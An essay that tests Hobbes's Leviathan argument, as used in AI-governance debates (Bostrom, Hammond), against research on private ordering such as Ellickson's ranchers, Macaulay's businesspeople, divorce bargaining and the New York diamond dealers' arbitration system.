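# Informal Order in the Shadow of the State, and Its Weight Against Leviathan Arguments for Controlling AI

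## The Leviathan argument, its critics, and the state in the background

According to the Leviathan argument, people cannot be secure from one another unless a common power can compel them all. It is named after Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war in England. A sovereign is a body with final authority and enough force to compel everyone within its reach. Hobbes thought that without one, people would live in a war of everyone against everyone.

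Sociologists, lawyers and economists have since collected cases that seem to prove Hobbes wrong. Diamond dealers, cattle ranchers and medieval merchants kept their promises and settled their quarrels with hardly any help from courts. This is usually called private ordering, in which a group makes its own rules, judges its own disputes and applies its own penalties. These cases matter to the debate about artificial intelligence because some people in it make a version of Hobbes's argument, fearing that only a single controlling power could keep dangerous AI in check. If diamond dealers can manage without a sovereign, perhaps AI developers can too, but the dealers may have relied on one all along.

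### Hobbes's argument

The argument starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. People with roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Whoever plants a field must expect others to come in force and take it, and the invaders then face the same danger from others.

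Mutual fear and distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", make this worse. A person who cannot tell which neighbours are dangerous does best to strike first. This holds even if only some people enjoy conquest, because the rest, who would be content within modest bounds, cannot survive for long on defence alone and have to seize power too. People also fight for reputation, even over a word or a smile. The result is war, by which Hobbes means a standing readiness to fight rather than constant battle, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days, not a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods under those conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds.

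Hobbes thinks reason recommends that each person give up the right to take whatever they like, provided that others do the same. But whoever disarms first can be attacked, and a promise to follow suit is unreliable, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Promises bind people through fear of what will happen if they break them, and where nobody can punish the breach, there is nothing to fear. *Leviathan* therefore presents only one solution, which is for people to set up a common power that can defend them against foreigners and against one another.

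Hobbes points readers who doubt all this to their own habits. They lock their doors at night, and their chests even against their own household, although they live among laws and armed officers. He also points to civil wars, to peoples in America who supposedly had no government beyond small families, and to kings. Kings have no common power over them, and they behave as the argument predicts, with forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But Hobbes adds that this rivalry does not bring the misery that lawless individuals suffer, because each king protects the work of his own subjects. David Singh Grewal's *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* devotes a whole part to Hobbes's "refusal of a global leviathan". Anyone who uses Hobbes to argue for a world authority over AI therefore has to explain why rivalry between sovereigns is no longer tolerable.

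### The argument applied to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers such a reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, some grey, and none so far black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A treaty between governments would not have helped much, and neither would a ban on physics, since the method would have leaked or someone else would have found it.

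Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary widely enough that a few actors would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

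Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even the certainty of getting caught would not deter them. Bostrom regards two remaining remedies as general. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt. The other is a global authority that can compel states to police their own citizens and to refrain from using a black-ball weapon themselves. In Bostrom's sketch of the policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software monitors the feed. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

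Bostrom's paper treats AI both as a means of cheap surveillance and as one of several technologies that might tempt states to strike first. He argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true or judge whether the remedies would be worth having overall. If the wrong people took control of a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), responding in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* before the journal version appeared, doubted that technology is making destruction so easy and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

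Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, approaches Hobbes through economics. Hammond imagines that cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes suddenly go on sale to everyone. People could give up their old ideas of privacy, line their houses with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everybody's glasses. They could not all agree to leave the glasses alone, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Hammond considers AI barely different from the glasses. The second essay restates Hobbes's case in terms of negative externalities, the costs that one person's actions impose on others. The more power a technology gives individuals, the more they can hurt each other, and societies where those costs are high tend to have either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

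Hammond's essays describe a society whose government could easily become a surveillance state (the "AI Leviathan") or collapse. Hammond hopes for something in between and does not want harsh enforcement. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the same picture for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. It takes its framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan" is one strong enough to suppress society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of absence, China after 1949 and Iran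 after 1979 as examples of despotism, and the United States as a country inside the corridor. Advanced AI could push a country out on either side, by helping officials watch everyone or by giving private groups powers that officials cannot match.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an AI Leviathan is a group of cooperating AIs, rather than a government, that restrains selfish AIs. This design has its own risks of collusion and concentrated power. A sovereign might also arise without anyone having argued for it. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gains so large a lead that it becomes a de facto world government. The note treats this as a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies over a private company, though only as one consideration among many.

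### A strong premise and a weak one

The Leviathan argument can rest on either of two premises. The strong premise is that there is no order at all without a sovereign. Hobbes comes close to it when he says that without a common power there is no law, property or industry. *Myths About the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* (2024) uses the name "Hobbesian hypothesis" for the related claim that everyone under a sovereign government is at least as well off as they would be outside it. Claims this sweeping are easy to test. A single well-documented group that lived in tolerable peace without a sovereign would refute the strong premise.

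Bostrom needs only the weak premise, that people without a sovereign have no adequate protection against catastrophic harm. The semi-anarchic world of his hypothesis is the present one, with its police forces, trade and treaties. It is orderly enough for most purposes, but it cannot stop every event of a particular kind.

Evidence against the strong premise may therefore not count against the weak one. A trading community can lose money to a swindler every year and carry on. To refute the weak premise, one would have to find informal penalties that prevented rare, enormous and irreversible harms by people who did not care about their reputation. In milder cases, where damage builds up slowly, as with greenhouse gases, Bostrom accepts that punishment after the fact is good enough and that a few offenders can slip through. Gossip and expulsion are punishments after the fact, so the experience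 of ranchers and merchants might have some bearing on these cases.

### The reply from private ordering

Peter Leeson, in *Poking Hobbes in the Eye*, observes that most people still think about statelessness as Hobbes did and take anarchy to mean chaos. The private-ordering literature denies the equation. Andrew Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, sets out the theory behind the denial with a pair of small games. Pat and Chris can each work or shirk on a joint project, with these payoffs (Pat's first):

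| | Chris works | Chris shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Pat works | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Pat shirks | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

Pat and Chris each earn more by shirking, whatever the other does. So both shirk and end up with 5 each, although both would prefer 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it captures Hobbes's point about promises, because agreeing to work gives neither of them a reason to do it. A Leviathan solves the problem with fines. In Rutten's second version, the fines cut every payoff to zero unless both players work, so neither gains by shirking.

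Repetition can also sustain cooperation, without the fines. Suppose Pat and Chris expect to deal with each other indefinitely, and Chris will never cooperate again if Pat cheats. Cheating then earns Pat 15 once and 5 in every later round, while working earns 10 in every round. Let *d* be the weight that Pat gives to the next round relative to the present one. Pat does at least as well by working if 10/(1 − *d*) is at least 15 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Pat therefore keeps the bargain as long as the next round counts for at least half as much as the present one.

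Most people do not deal with the same partner every day, but they may deal with the same circle of people, who can agree to shun anyone who cheats one of them. This works only if news of cheating spreads. Rutten notes that communities often reduce the amount of news members need to follow by appointing someone to hear disputes and announce a result. In parts of East Africa, a "leopard-skin chief" settled quarrels over cattle. He had no power to enforce his decisions, but the parties complied partly because others would have punished them if they had not.

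The legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1989) argues in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* that Hobbes succumbed to "legal centralism", the belief that the state alone creates property rights. Whalers of many nations had worked out who owned a harpooned whale, apparently without any authority telling them. Ellickson's wider claim is that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that make the group as a whole richer. A group is close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give each of them the power and the information to keep the others in line. Ellickson developed the idea further in a later book, *Order Without Law*, which drew on fieldwork among Californian ranchers. Bryan Caplan (1992) summarised its argument in a review as saying that order does not require law, nor law legislation.

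That seriously weakens the strong premise if the cases are sound. The theory is less effective against the weak premise, because Ellickson's hypothesis covers "the ordinary run of problems" inside a close-knit group, and a catastrophe is not an ordinary problem. The calculation for Pat also assumes that there will be a next round, that Chris will still be there to retaliate, and that Pat cares what happens then. In "The Irrelevance of Law," his review of Ellickson's book for *Reason*, the economist David Friedman suggests a further limit. Norms spread when a few people can profit by adopting them among themselves, so a norm that helps only if everyone obeys it is unlikely to get started. Whalers, for example, had rules for dividing up whales but none to prevent overhunting.

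### The state in the background

The people in these cases also all lived under a state, even if they seldom called on it. Rutten lists businessmen in Wisconsin, diamond merchants in New York, ranchers in California and rice farmers in Sri Lanka as "people doing quite well without the state", but seldom using a state is different from not having one. In *Beastly Neighbors*, another review of Ellickson's book, Barbara Yngvesson describes it as a familiar tale of "law avoidance by middle-class neighbors", which implies that there was law to avoid.

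The state-background objection is that a supposed case of order without a sovereign in fact depended on state law or state force. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey, whose article Rutten was answering, makes a friendlier version of this objection. He treats private norms and the state as complements, with the state enforcing norms when the group can no longer do so. If Macey is right, many of the famous examples show what people can do under a sovereign and are little evidence of what they could do without one.

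The objection is too easy, though, if all it requires is a courthouse somewhere in the county. Influence can also run from the group to the court. In the dozen reported British and American cases about who owned a whale, Ellickson found, judges accepted the whalers' customs wherever somebody had proved them. To get anywhere one has to say what the state actually supplied. It can help in five ways:

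- Keeping the peace. The state stops people from settling their disputes by violence. Police patrol the streets through which a jeweller carries a bag of stones.
- Defining property. The state fixes who owns what and who answers for damage. In some districts of California the law expects farmers to fence cattle out, and in others it expects ranchers to fence them in.
- Enforcing contracts and awards. The state makes people pay what they owe. If the loser of a private arbitration refuses, a court can confirm the award, which turns the arbitrator's decision into an enforceable judgment.
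- Licensing who may take part. The state decides who may enter a trade. Before ride-sharing apps arrived, as Hammond recalls in the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, every city regulated its own taxi service.
- Threatening to step in. The state leaves a group to govern itself but could always do otherwise. A government that sees an AI company growing too powerful can seize control of it or, as Forethought points out, merely threaten to.

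A state can supply one of these and withhold the rest. It may police a market but refuse to hear the traders' lawsuits. So when someone cites a group as proof against Hobbes, the first question is which of these the state supplied.

The evidence on how people settle disputes informally has gaps. Interviews show what people say they would do in a dispute, which may differ from what they do. Court files cover only the disputes that private methods failed to settle. Ellickson's best sources for the whalers' customs, for example, are reports of cases in which whalers sued each other. No archive lists the disputes that never arose because both sides could guess how a judge would rule, an effect lawyers call the shadow of the law.

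The last and hardest question is whether the order would have lasted without the state's help. The useful evidence comes from places where that help was missing, stopped, or differed between otherwise similar groups. Even a good comparison usually tests only one kind of support. For example, Californian ranchers treated stray cattle the same way under both fencing rules, which suggests that their good behaviour did not depend on that piece of property law. But the police were present under both rules, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without them.

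## How a court that nobody uses can still affect behaviour

The groups in the private-ordering literature hardly ever go to court, but the law may still affect how they behave. If everyone behaves well for fear of being taken to court, there is little to sue over. Lawsuits would also be rare if the law were irrelevant, so we can't tell from their rarity whether the law matters.

### Businesspeople who ignore their contracts

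Some of the best evidence that trade needs little help from contract law comes from Wisconsin. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers at 43 companies and six law firms. Many of the companies, most of them manufacturers, traded without a proper contract. A buyer would send an order form with its terms in small print on the back, the seller would accept on a form with different terms, and both would file the forms unread. One packaging maker checked its orders from a few days in each of four years and found that 60 to 75 per cent had no agreed terms or no contract at all. The firm had good reason to worry, because it printed the packaging with the customer's design and could not salvage it afterwards.

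Businesspeople paid no more attention to the law when something went wrong. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he asked about lawsuits had ever been through a trial over a contract. Of the 58,293 civil actions filed in the federal trial courts in fiscal year 1961, only 2,779 (less than 5 per cent) concerned private contracts.

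Much of the pressure to keep agreements came from informal sanctions instead of the courts. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for up to 25 years, swapping gossip about shortages and competitors. Some buyers sent their suppliers report cards, and a supplier's managers could punish the staff responsible for too many Ds and Fs. Firms that paid late risked a bad credit report, and firms that sold poor goods were discussed at the country club.

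Wisconsin courts probably would not have enforced agreements to supply as much of a product as the customer turned out to need. Yet seven of the people Macaulay interviewed said their firms used such agreements regularly, and none thought the lack of a legal sanction made any difference, although three were company lawyers who knew the rule. This is much better evidence of the law's irrelevance than a low number of lawsuits, because the parties knew that a suit would probably fail and traded anyway. But it covers only one kind of promise. A court would presumably still have made a customer pay for goods that had already arrived.

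Other interviews point the opposite way. Macaulay noted that legal rights can affect a negotiation even when nobody mentions them, since demanding what both sides accept as a right is different from begging for a favour. One sales manager took great care over contracts because a customer had sued a competitor for more than half a million dollars. People also went to court once they had no relationship left to protect. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was brought by a dealer, often a car dealer, whose manufacturer had cancelled the franchise. These dealers had lost a large investment and had no future orders to risk by suing.

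Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that its sample might be badly biased. Seventeen of the companies made machinery, and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. His findings fit best where products are standard, customers come back, and a single default is unlikely to ruin anyone.

### Bargaining over a divorce

Divorce shows more clearly how the law affects people who settle. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) estimated that couples contested fewer than one in ten American divorces in court. In the rest, judges mostly approved whatever the couple had agreed. Uncontested divorce hearings in Connecticut lasted four minutes on average. In England, courts changed where the child would live in only 0.6 per cent of uncontested cases. Judges seem to have had little direct effect on these settlements, but the law could still influence the terms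 couples agreed on.

Divorcing spouses can compare a settlement offer with what a judge would order. Mnookin and Kornhauser call these expected results "bargaining chips" and illustrate them with a couple who have no children and own $10,000 in stock. A trial would cost each spouse $1,000. If a judge would certainly split the stock equally, each would have $4,000 after a trial, so neither should accept less than that. They will probably settle on $5,000 each and save the fees. If the law instead gave the wife 70 per cent, she would have $6,000 after a trial and he would have $2,000, so any settlement would have to leave her between $6,000 and $8,000. A husband who expected $5,000 would lose at least $1,000 because the law changed, even if neither spouse went to court.

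Private settlements can differ greatly from what a judge would have ordered, even when both spouses have the judge in mind. The rules on custody and maintenance were so vague that even lawyers had trouble predicting the result, and a spouse who dreads uncertainty may accept a poor offer to avoid the risk of going to court. A spouse who can more easily pay the fees and bear the strain of a trial also has an advantage.

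Couples also have ways to enforce a bargain themselves. If a father stops paying child support, the mother may make it harder for him to visit, and if she obstructs his visits, he may stop paying. Courts in most states rejected both excuses, but retaliation was faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that this gives a father a reason to pay in monthly instalments, because after paying a lump sum he would have nothing left to withhold. The law determines much of what the parents agree to, and the threat of retaliation helps hold them to it.

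In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law: Divorce Laws and Family Distress*, Stevenson and Wolfers compared American states that reformed their divorce laws at different times, and found a large fall in suicides among women after the reforms. One possible reason is that a wife who can leave without her husband's consent has more power over how he treats her, even if she stays. But some women did leave, so the fall in suicides can't show how much the law changed the marriages that continued.

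*The Elusive Shadow of the Law* is more sceptical and treats the law's effect on negotiations as an open question. The study, which drew on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, hypothesises that the effect depends on how people frame their claims, how they use their lawyers, and whether they seek information from others. A rule can hardly affect how someone bargains if neither they nor their lawyer has heard of it.

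The legal scholar Marc Galanter extended the argument from divorce to courts in general. In *Radiating Effects of Courts* (1983), he argued that courts help settle disputes mainly by providing a background of norms and procedures against which people negotiate. People learn from past cases what rules a judge would apply, what they might win, and how difficult and expensive winning would be. Galanter argued that the effect of this information varies with people's resources and the norms they already have.

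Galanter did not credit courts with all social order. Tamanaha explains in *A Holistic Vision of the Socio-Legal Terrain* that Galanter also studied the rules that universities, hospitals and sports leagues make and enforce, and thought that official law was often remote from them. His position poses a problem for both sides of the debate about private ordering, because courts affect behaviour far beyond the cases they hear, but nobody can assume that they affect it everywhere.

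### Adding a court to a repeated game

A small extension of the game that Pat and Chris played shows how a court can matter without hearing a case. Suppose a trader can gain *g* once by cheating a partner. The partner then refuses to deal with the trader again, which costs the trader a surplus *s* in every later period. With *d* again as the weight on the next period, the lost surpluses are worth *ds* + *d*²*s* + *d*³*s* and so on, which adds up to *ds*/(1 − *d*). Honesty therefore pays if

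*ds*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

If *s* = 10, *g* = 60 and *d* = 0.8, the left side is 8/0.2 = 40, which is less than 60, so the trader cheats. Now suppose there is a court in which a cheated partner could sue, and the trader expects this to cost 25 on average, perhaps because there is an even chance of having to pay 50. Cheating then costs 40 + 25 = 65, which is more than 60, so the trader stays honest and nobody uses the court.

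The trader in this market would cheat if the court were taken away, but an observer who found no lawsuits and plenty of talk about reputation might well conclude that reputation was enough. If the temptation were only 30, the observer would find the same lack of lawsuits, and the conclusion would be right, because the loss of future business alone would outweigh the temptation. To tell the two markets apart, the observer would have to know how large the temptation is or see what happens when the court closes.

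Both the court and the partner's refusal to deal are needed to keep this trader honest. The refusal supplies most of the deterrent but is not enough alone, and neither is the court's penalty of 25, which is less than the temptation of 60. Combined with the refusal, even a fairly weak court is enough, since the expected penalty only has to be 20 or more.

The penalty deters the trader only if the trader believes the partner might sue. Macaulay's businesspeople had many reasons not to, such as lawyers' fees, lost work days for senior staff, and the likely end of the relationship. In the game, cheating already ends the relationship, which removes the last of these reasons, much as it did for the car dealers. A reputation for spite can also make the threat more believable. Mnookin and Kornhauser observe that a threat to litigate at a loss is usually hard to believe unless the other side thinks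 the person making it would enjoy the fight.

### State coercion and private coercion

In the game, the court's 25 and the partner's 40 come from different kinds of coercion. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, complains that scholars have often failed to keep these apart. Some private arrangements work because the state would ultimately enforce them, and for these Richman keeps the phrase "shadow of the law". Others rely on shunning, shame or violence by private people, and these Richman calls "order without law", after Ellickson's book. An arrangement of either kind can be casual or highly organised, so its appearance is a poor guide to what holds it together. Richman's own examples fit into a table:

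| | Casual | Organised |
|---|---|---|
| State coercion | Macaulay's businesspeople | Commercial arbitration, as offered by the American Arbitration Association |
| Private coercion | Californian ranchers who gossip about a bad neighbour | Medieval merchants who boycott anyone with an unpaid judgment |

In ordinary arbitration, the parties choose and pay private arbitrators, but the loser complies knowing that a court would enforce the award. A trade association's tribunal may look the same but depend on members refusing to deal with anyone who defies it. According to Richman, New York's diamond dealers rely on this second kind of enforcement.

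Richman argues that industries organise boycotts where the courts cannot enforce their bargains well enough. Scholars often explain private tribunals by their speed, low cost and expert judges, but an industry can have all of these and still leave enforcement to the courts. Boycotts also have a serious drawback. They make promises believable only among insiders with a reputation to lose, which keeps newcomers out, whereas courts can enforce agreements between strangers. Richman thinks this explains why private legal systems are rare and why most historical ones dissolved once public courts emerged.

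The distinction is useful, but some groups belong in both rows of Richman's table. In *Privatizing Commercial Law* (*Regulation*, 2001), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield attributes compliance in trade associations to both the association's power to expel a member and the state's power to enforce the membership contract. Hadfield writes that stock exchanges before the 1930s were almost wholly private but were still connected to public law through that contract. The trader in the game also belongs in both rows, because the trader would cheat if either penalty disappeared.

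Richman's categories also cover only the enforcement of bargains. A group may rely on shunning alone to punish cheats and still depend on the police to stop a shunned trader from coming back with a gun.

### How courts can weaken informal order

So far the court has only discouraged cheating, but it can also encourage it by making shunning less harmful. A shunned trader loses valuable business, but a good court makes it safer to deal with people one doesn't trust. Suppose partners who have fallen out can still earn 6 a period by trading under formal contracts. A cheat then loses 4 a period instead of 10, and the loss of future business falls from 40 to 0.8 × 4/0.2 = 16. Adding the expected court penalty of 25 gives a total loss of 41. This is less than the 60 gained by cheating, so the trader cheats again.

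The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy made a related argument about pay in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). A firm may promise a bonus for good work that no court could measure. Workers have less reason to believe the promise if the firm could break it and still manage well with enforceable contracts.

In the example, the court adds a penalty of 25 but removes 24 from the cost of losing a partner, so the total cost of cheating rises only from 40 to 41. If the expected penalty were 10, the total would be 26, and a trader facing a temptation of 30 would be honest without the court but dishonest with it. This complicates the state-background objection, because a court behind a private order may strengthen or weaken the group's own penalties. Critics who find such a court often assume that the order would have been weaker without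 it.

Law might also change how people feel about keeping their word. Some businesspeople in Macaulay's study disliked detailed contracts because they suggested a lack of trust and encouraged each side to do no more than the contract required. One said he would fight back in every way he could if a customer threatened to sue, because he would not be "treated like a criminal".

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) tested in a laboratory how the probability of enforcement after a breach affects whether people honour contracts. In the game, as in hiring a builder, one participant decides whether to enter a contract without knowing whether the other will perform it. The other then performs or breaks the agreement. Participants in the builder's position honoured the contract more often when the probability of enforcement was high or low than when it was in between.

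The explanation is that under weak enforcement, owners have to look for builders they can trust, so trustworthy builders do well. Strong enforcement deters cheating directly. Under intermediate enforcement, owners feel safe enough to hire almost anyone, but the penalty is too unlikely to stop a builder from cheating. Dishonest builders then do better than honest ones, and honesty declines. Economists call this crowding out. The finding gives reason not to assume that a little law must be better than none. But the "law" in the experiment was only a probability of enforcement that the experimenters had chosen, and the participants had none of the shared history that holds a close-knit group together.

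Other experiments suggest that crowding out may not be a general rule. Panganiban (2015) varied both third-party enforcement and whether participants belonged to the same group. Stronger enforcement made people more willing to trust. Shared membership did not, but it made them more likely to keep their side of the bargain. Law and group loyalty apparently solved different parts of the problem of cooperation.

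Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) argue that trust and enforcement can strengthen each other. In their experiments, better enforcement produced large gains from trade when trust was already high, and little or no gain when it was low. They explain that better enforcement makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them, because expectations are self-fulfilling: people cooperate when they expect others to, and hold back when they expect to be cheated. If the same is true outside the laboratory, communities whose members already trust each other may gain the most from having courts, even though they seem to need them least.

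## New York diamond dealers

The Diamond Dealers Club in Manhattan is one of the best-known modern examples of private ordering. It is a bourse, or private trading club, whose members sell each other diamonds on credit, often with only a handshake. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein concluded in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) that the trade had "systematically rejected state-created law" and replaced it with its own rules, judges and penalties. If so, the Club is impressive evidence against Hobbes, because a dishonest dealer can carry away a fortune in one pocket. But New York's courts will enforce the Club's judgments on request, and scholars disagree about how much that matters.

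### How the Club keeps its members honest

Diamond dealers depend on credit. A manufacturer who buys rough (uncut) stones needs three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell them. Most dealers have little cash to spare, and banks are reluctant to lend to the smaller ones. Sellers therefore often let a buyer take the stones and pay in 30 or 60 days. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller may in turn be unable to pay other dealers.

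Under the Club's rules, an oral deal binds both sides once they have said *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing). Writing is useful mainly where reputation is bad at enforcing deals. For example, a buyer who regretted an offer could dodge the seller's calls until it expired, and nobody could prove it was deliberate. So the buyer seals the stone in an envelope with the terms written on the outside and signs across the seal. The offer stands until one o'clock the next day. A seller who can't reach the buyer can accept by writing on the envelope and having a member of the Club's board certify the time.

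When Bernstein studied the Club, it had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the Club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. Every member signed an agreement to take any diamond dispute with another member to the Club's arbitrators, who were fellow dealers elected for two years. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion. The arbitrators followed trade custom rather than New York contract law, gave no written reasons, and could award whatever they thought fit. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where it was. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and donate $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

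Members brought about 150 disputes a year. Bernstein reports that members settled an estimated 85 per cent of them in compulsory conciliation and that 30 to 40 went to judgment. These figures don't quite match, since 15 per cent of 150 is only 22 or 23. Elsewhere the article gives a settlement rate of 80 to 85 per cent, and at 80 per cent, 30 disputes would be left for judgment. By any of these figures, members settled most disputes before the arbitrators had to decide.

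The Club kept a dispute secret as long as the loser paid. After ten working days without payment, it posted the decision in the clubroom with the loser's photograph and passed the news to the other bourses in a world federation of twenty. It could also suspend or expel the defaulter. Members who went bankrupt had to arrange to repay their debts in full, even if a bankruptcy court would have written some of them off. Members avoid trading with someone the Club has expelled because dealing with a known defaulter would damage their own reputations. No rule forbids such trades, as the legal scholar Barak Richman (2009) points out in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*.

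### What the state supplied

The courts played a larger role than the phrase "opting out" suggests. They would not hear a lawsuit between members over a matter the Club was willing to arbitrate, because both had signed a binding arbitration agreement. Otherwise a member who expected to lose in arbitration could have sued in a New York court, where a judgment might take three years.

A court could also confirm an award. If the winner had to go to court for this, the bylaws added 15 per cent to the award to cover legal expenses, and the hearing would make the loser's default public.

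Judges set aside awards for unfair procedure but did not review whether the arbitrators had reached the right result. In *Goldfinger v. Lisker* (1986) the court threw out a Club award because an arbitrator had spoken privately with one side. In *Rabinowitz v. Olewski* (1984) the court sent the case to an independent arbitrator after a letter surfaced in the Club accusing one party of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization. This supervision may make dealers more willing to give up their right to sue. Courts have also backed the Club against its own members. In 1965 a New York court upheld the Club's suspension of a dealer who had broken its rules on debt.

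State property law was harder for the dealers to avoid. Dealers often entrust stones to someone else to sell, and by trade custom the stones still belong to the person who handed them over. When the person holding the stones went bankrupt, courts usually rejected this custom, and the owner lost the stones to the other creditors. As a result, some dealers began to draw up formal documents for these arrangements. Dealers could rely on a handshake with each other, but banks and insurance companies, which had no interest in keeping the trade's secrets, wanted contracts that a court would enforce.

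The police protected the dealers from people whom the Club could not punish, such as armed robbers, who would not be deterred by the threat of having their photograph posted on a clubroom wall. Even with the police nearby, many dealers preferred not to let others know that they had valuable stones.

### De Beers and the rabbinical courts

The dealers also answered to powers other than the state. When Bernstein wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. It sold them at ten viewings a year in London to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers, including many of the Club's most important members. De Beers offered each dealer a box of stones at a fixed price and did not invite back anyone who refused it. It monitored these dealers and gave better stones to those who followed its rules. It also helped the world federation persuade dealers in new cutting centres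 to set up bourses and arbitration systems, because those dealers had to cooperate to get rough stones.

De Beers's dominance of supply probably made the Club's penalties more frightening, because a dealer whom the bourses shunned had few other places to buy. But Bernstein does not describe De Beers punishing people who defied the Club's arbitrators, and De Beers did not control the bourses, which had formed their federation partly to bargain with it.

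Many members were Orthodox Jews, so the Club could also call on religious authority. Its arbitrators sometimes brought a case in a rabbinical court against a member who would not pay, and the court could ban the defaulter from the Jewish community. Milder penalties, such as losing honours in the synagogue or a place at a selective school, were more common. The legal scholar Tehila Sagy notes in *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011) that where families arrange marriages, a parent's bad reputation can also spoil the children's chances of a good match.

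*Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts* (Richman 2002) argues that the diamond trade could not work without these penalties. In most trades the loss of future business is enough to deter cheating, but diamonds are so valuable that a single theft can be worth more than a career in the trade. In the repeated game from the previous section, suppose that a place in the trade is worth an extra $100,000 a year to a dealer, and that each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Losing that place costs the dealer 0.9 × $100,000/0.1 = $900,000. A dealer holding $2 million of stones not yet paid for would therefore gain by disappearing with them, unless the dealer's family and community could impose penalties at least as bad for the dealer as losing another $1.1 million.

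Richman thinks family and community ties can keep dealers honest even when the temptation to cheat is great. Most dealers belong to family firms and hope to leave their good name to their children, so even someone about to retire has a reason to stay honest. Ultra-Orthodox brokers and cutters often have little money of their own, but if they cheated, they would have to leave the community around which they have built their lives. Bernstein gives these ties a smaller role and thinks overwhelming temptations are unlikely in practice, partly because the largest stones usually go to public auction. But auctions remove only some of the temptation, since a packet of smaller stones can be just as tempting.

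If Richman is right, the dealers have found a substitute for Hobbes's common power, but other trades can't easily copy it. A rabbinical court cannot arrest anybody, and its ban, though terrifying to someone who wants to stay in the community, means little to someone who is ready to leave.

### Rarely needed, or useless?

Bernstein and Richman agree that dealers keep their bargains mainly to protect their reputations, but they disagree about how much the courts help. Bernstein thinks that the winner of an arbitration can have a court confirm the award but rarely needs to. Richman thinks that confirmation "would be futile". He argues that industries organise boycotts where the courts can't enforce their bargains, and that diamond sales are an extreme case. Stones are easy to hide, hard to trace and valuable everywhere, so a dishonest buyer can be abroad with the money before a court acts. Richman's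 example is Martin Frankel, a financier who arranged to buy more than $10 million of diamonds before trying to flee the American authorities.

Bernstein's main evidence is that winners seldom ask a court to confirm their awards. But losers may be paying at once because they know that a judge would confirm the award, add 15 per cent and expose the default.

Bernstein also has less ambiguous evidence that dealers could trade without arbitration. They said they traded with nonmembers on exactly the same terms as with members, although nonmembers had not agreed to arbitrate. If arbitration were essential, sellers would presumably charge nonmembers more or insist on cash. Nonmembers also rarely sued each other. But this is evidence about the Club's arbitrators rather than the courts, since two nonmembers can sue each other whenever they like. It also relies on what dealers said about themselves,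 and some acted as if arbitration mattered. In the early 1980s, some left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it didn't offer arbitration.

Bernstein's article reports that by 1992 the Club no longer expelled a member for ignoring an award until a court had affirmed the arbitrators' decision. This fits badly with the claim that confirmation was rarely necessary, since expulsion was the most severe punishment in the Club's rules. The Club could still post the member's photograph without asking a judge, and that may have been the more important penalty.

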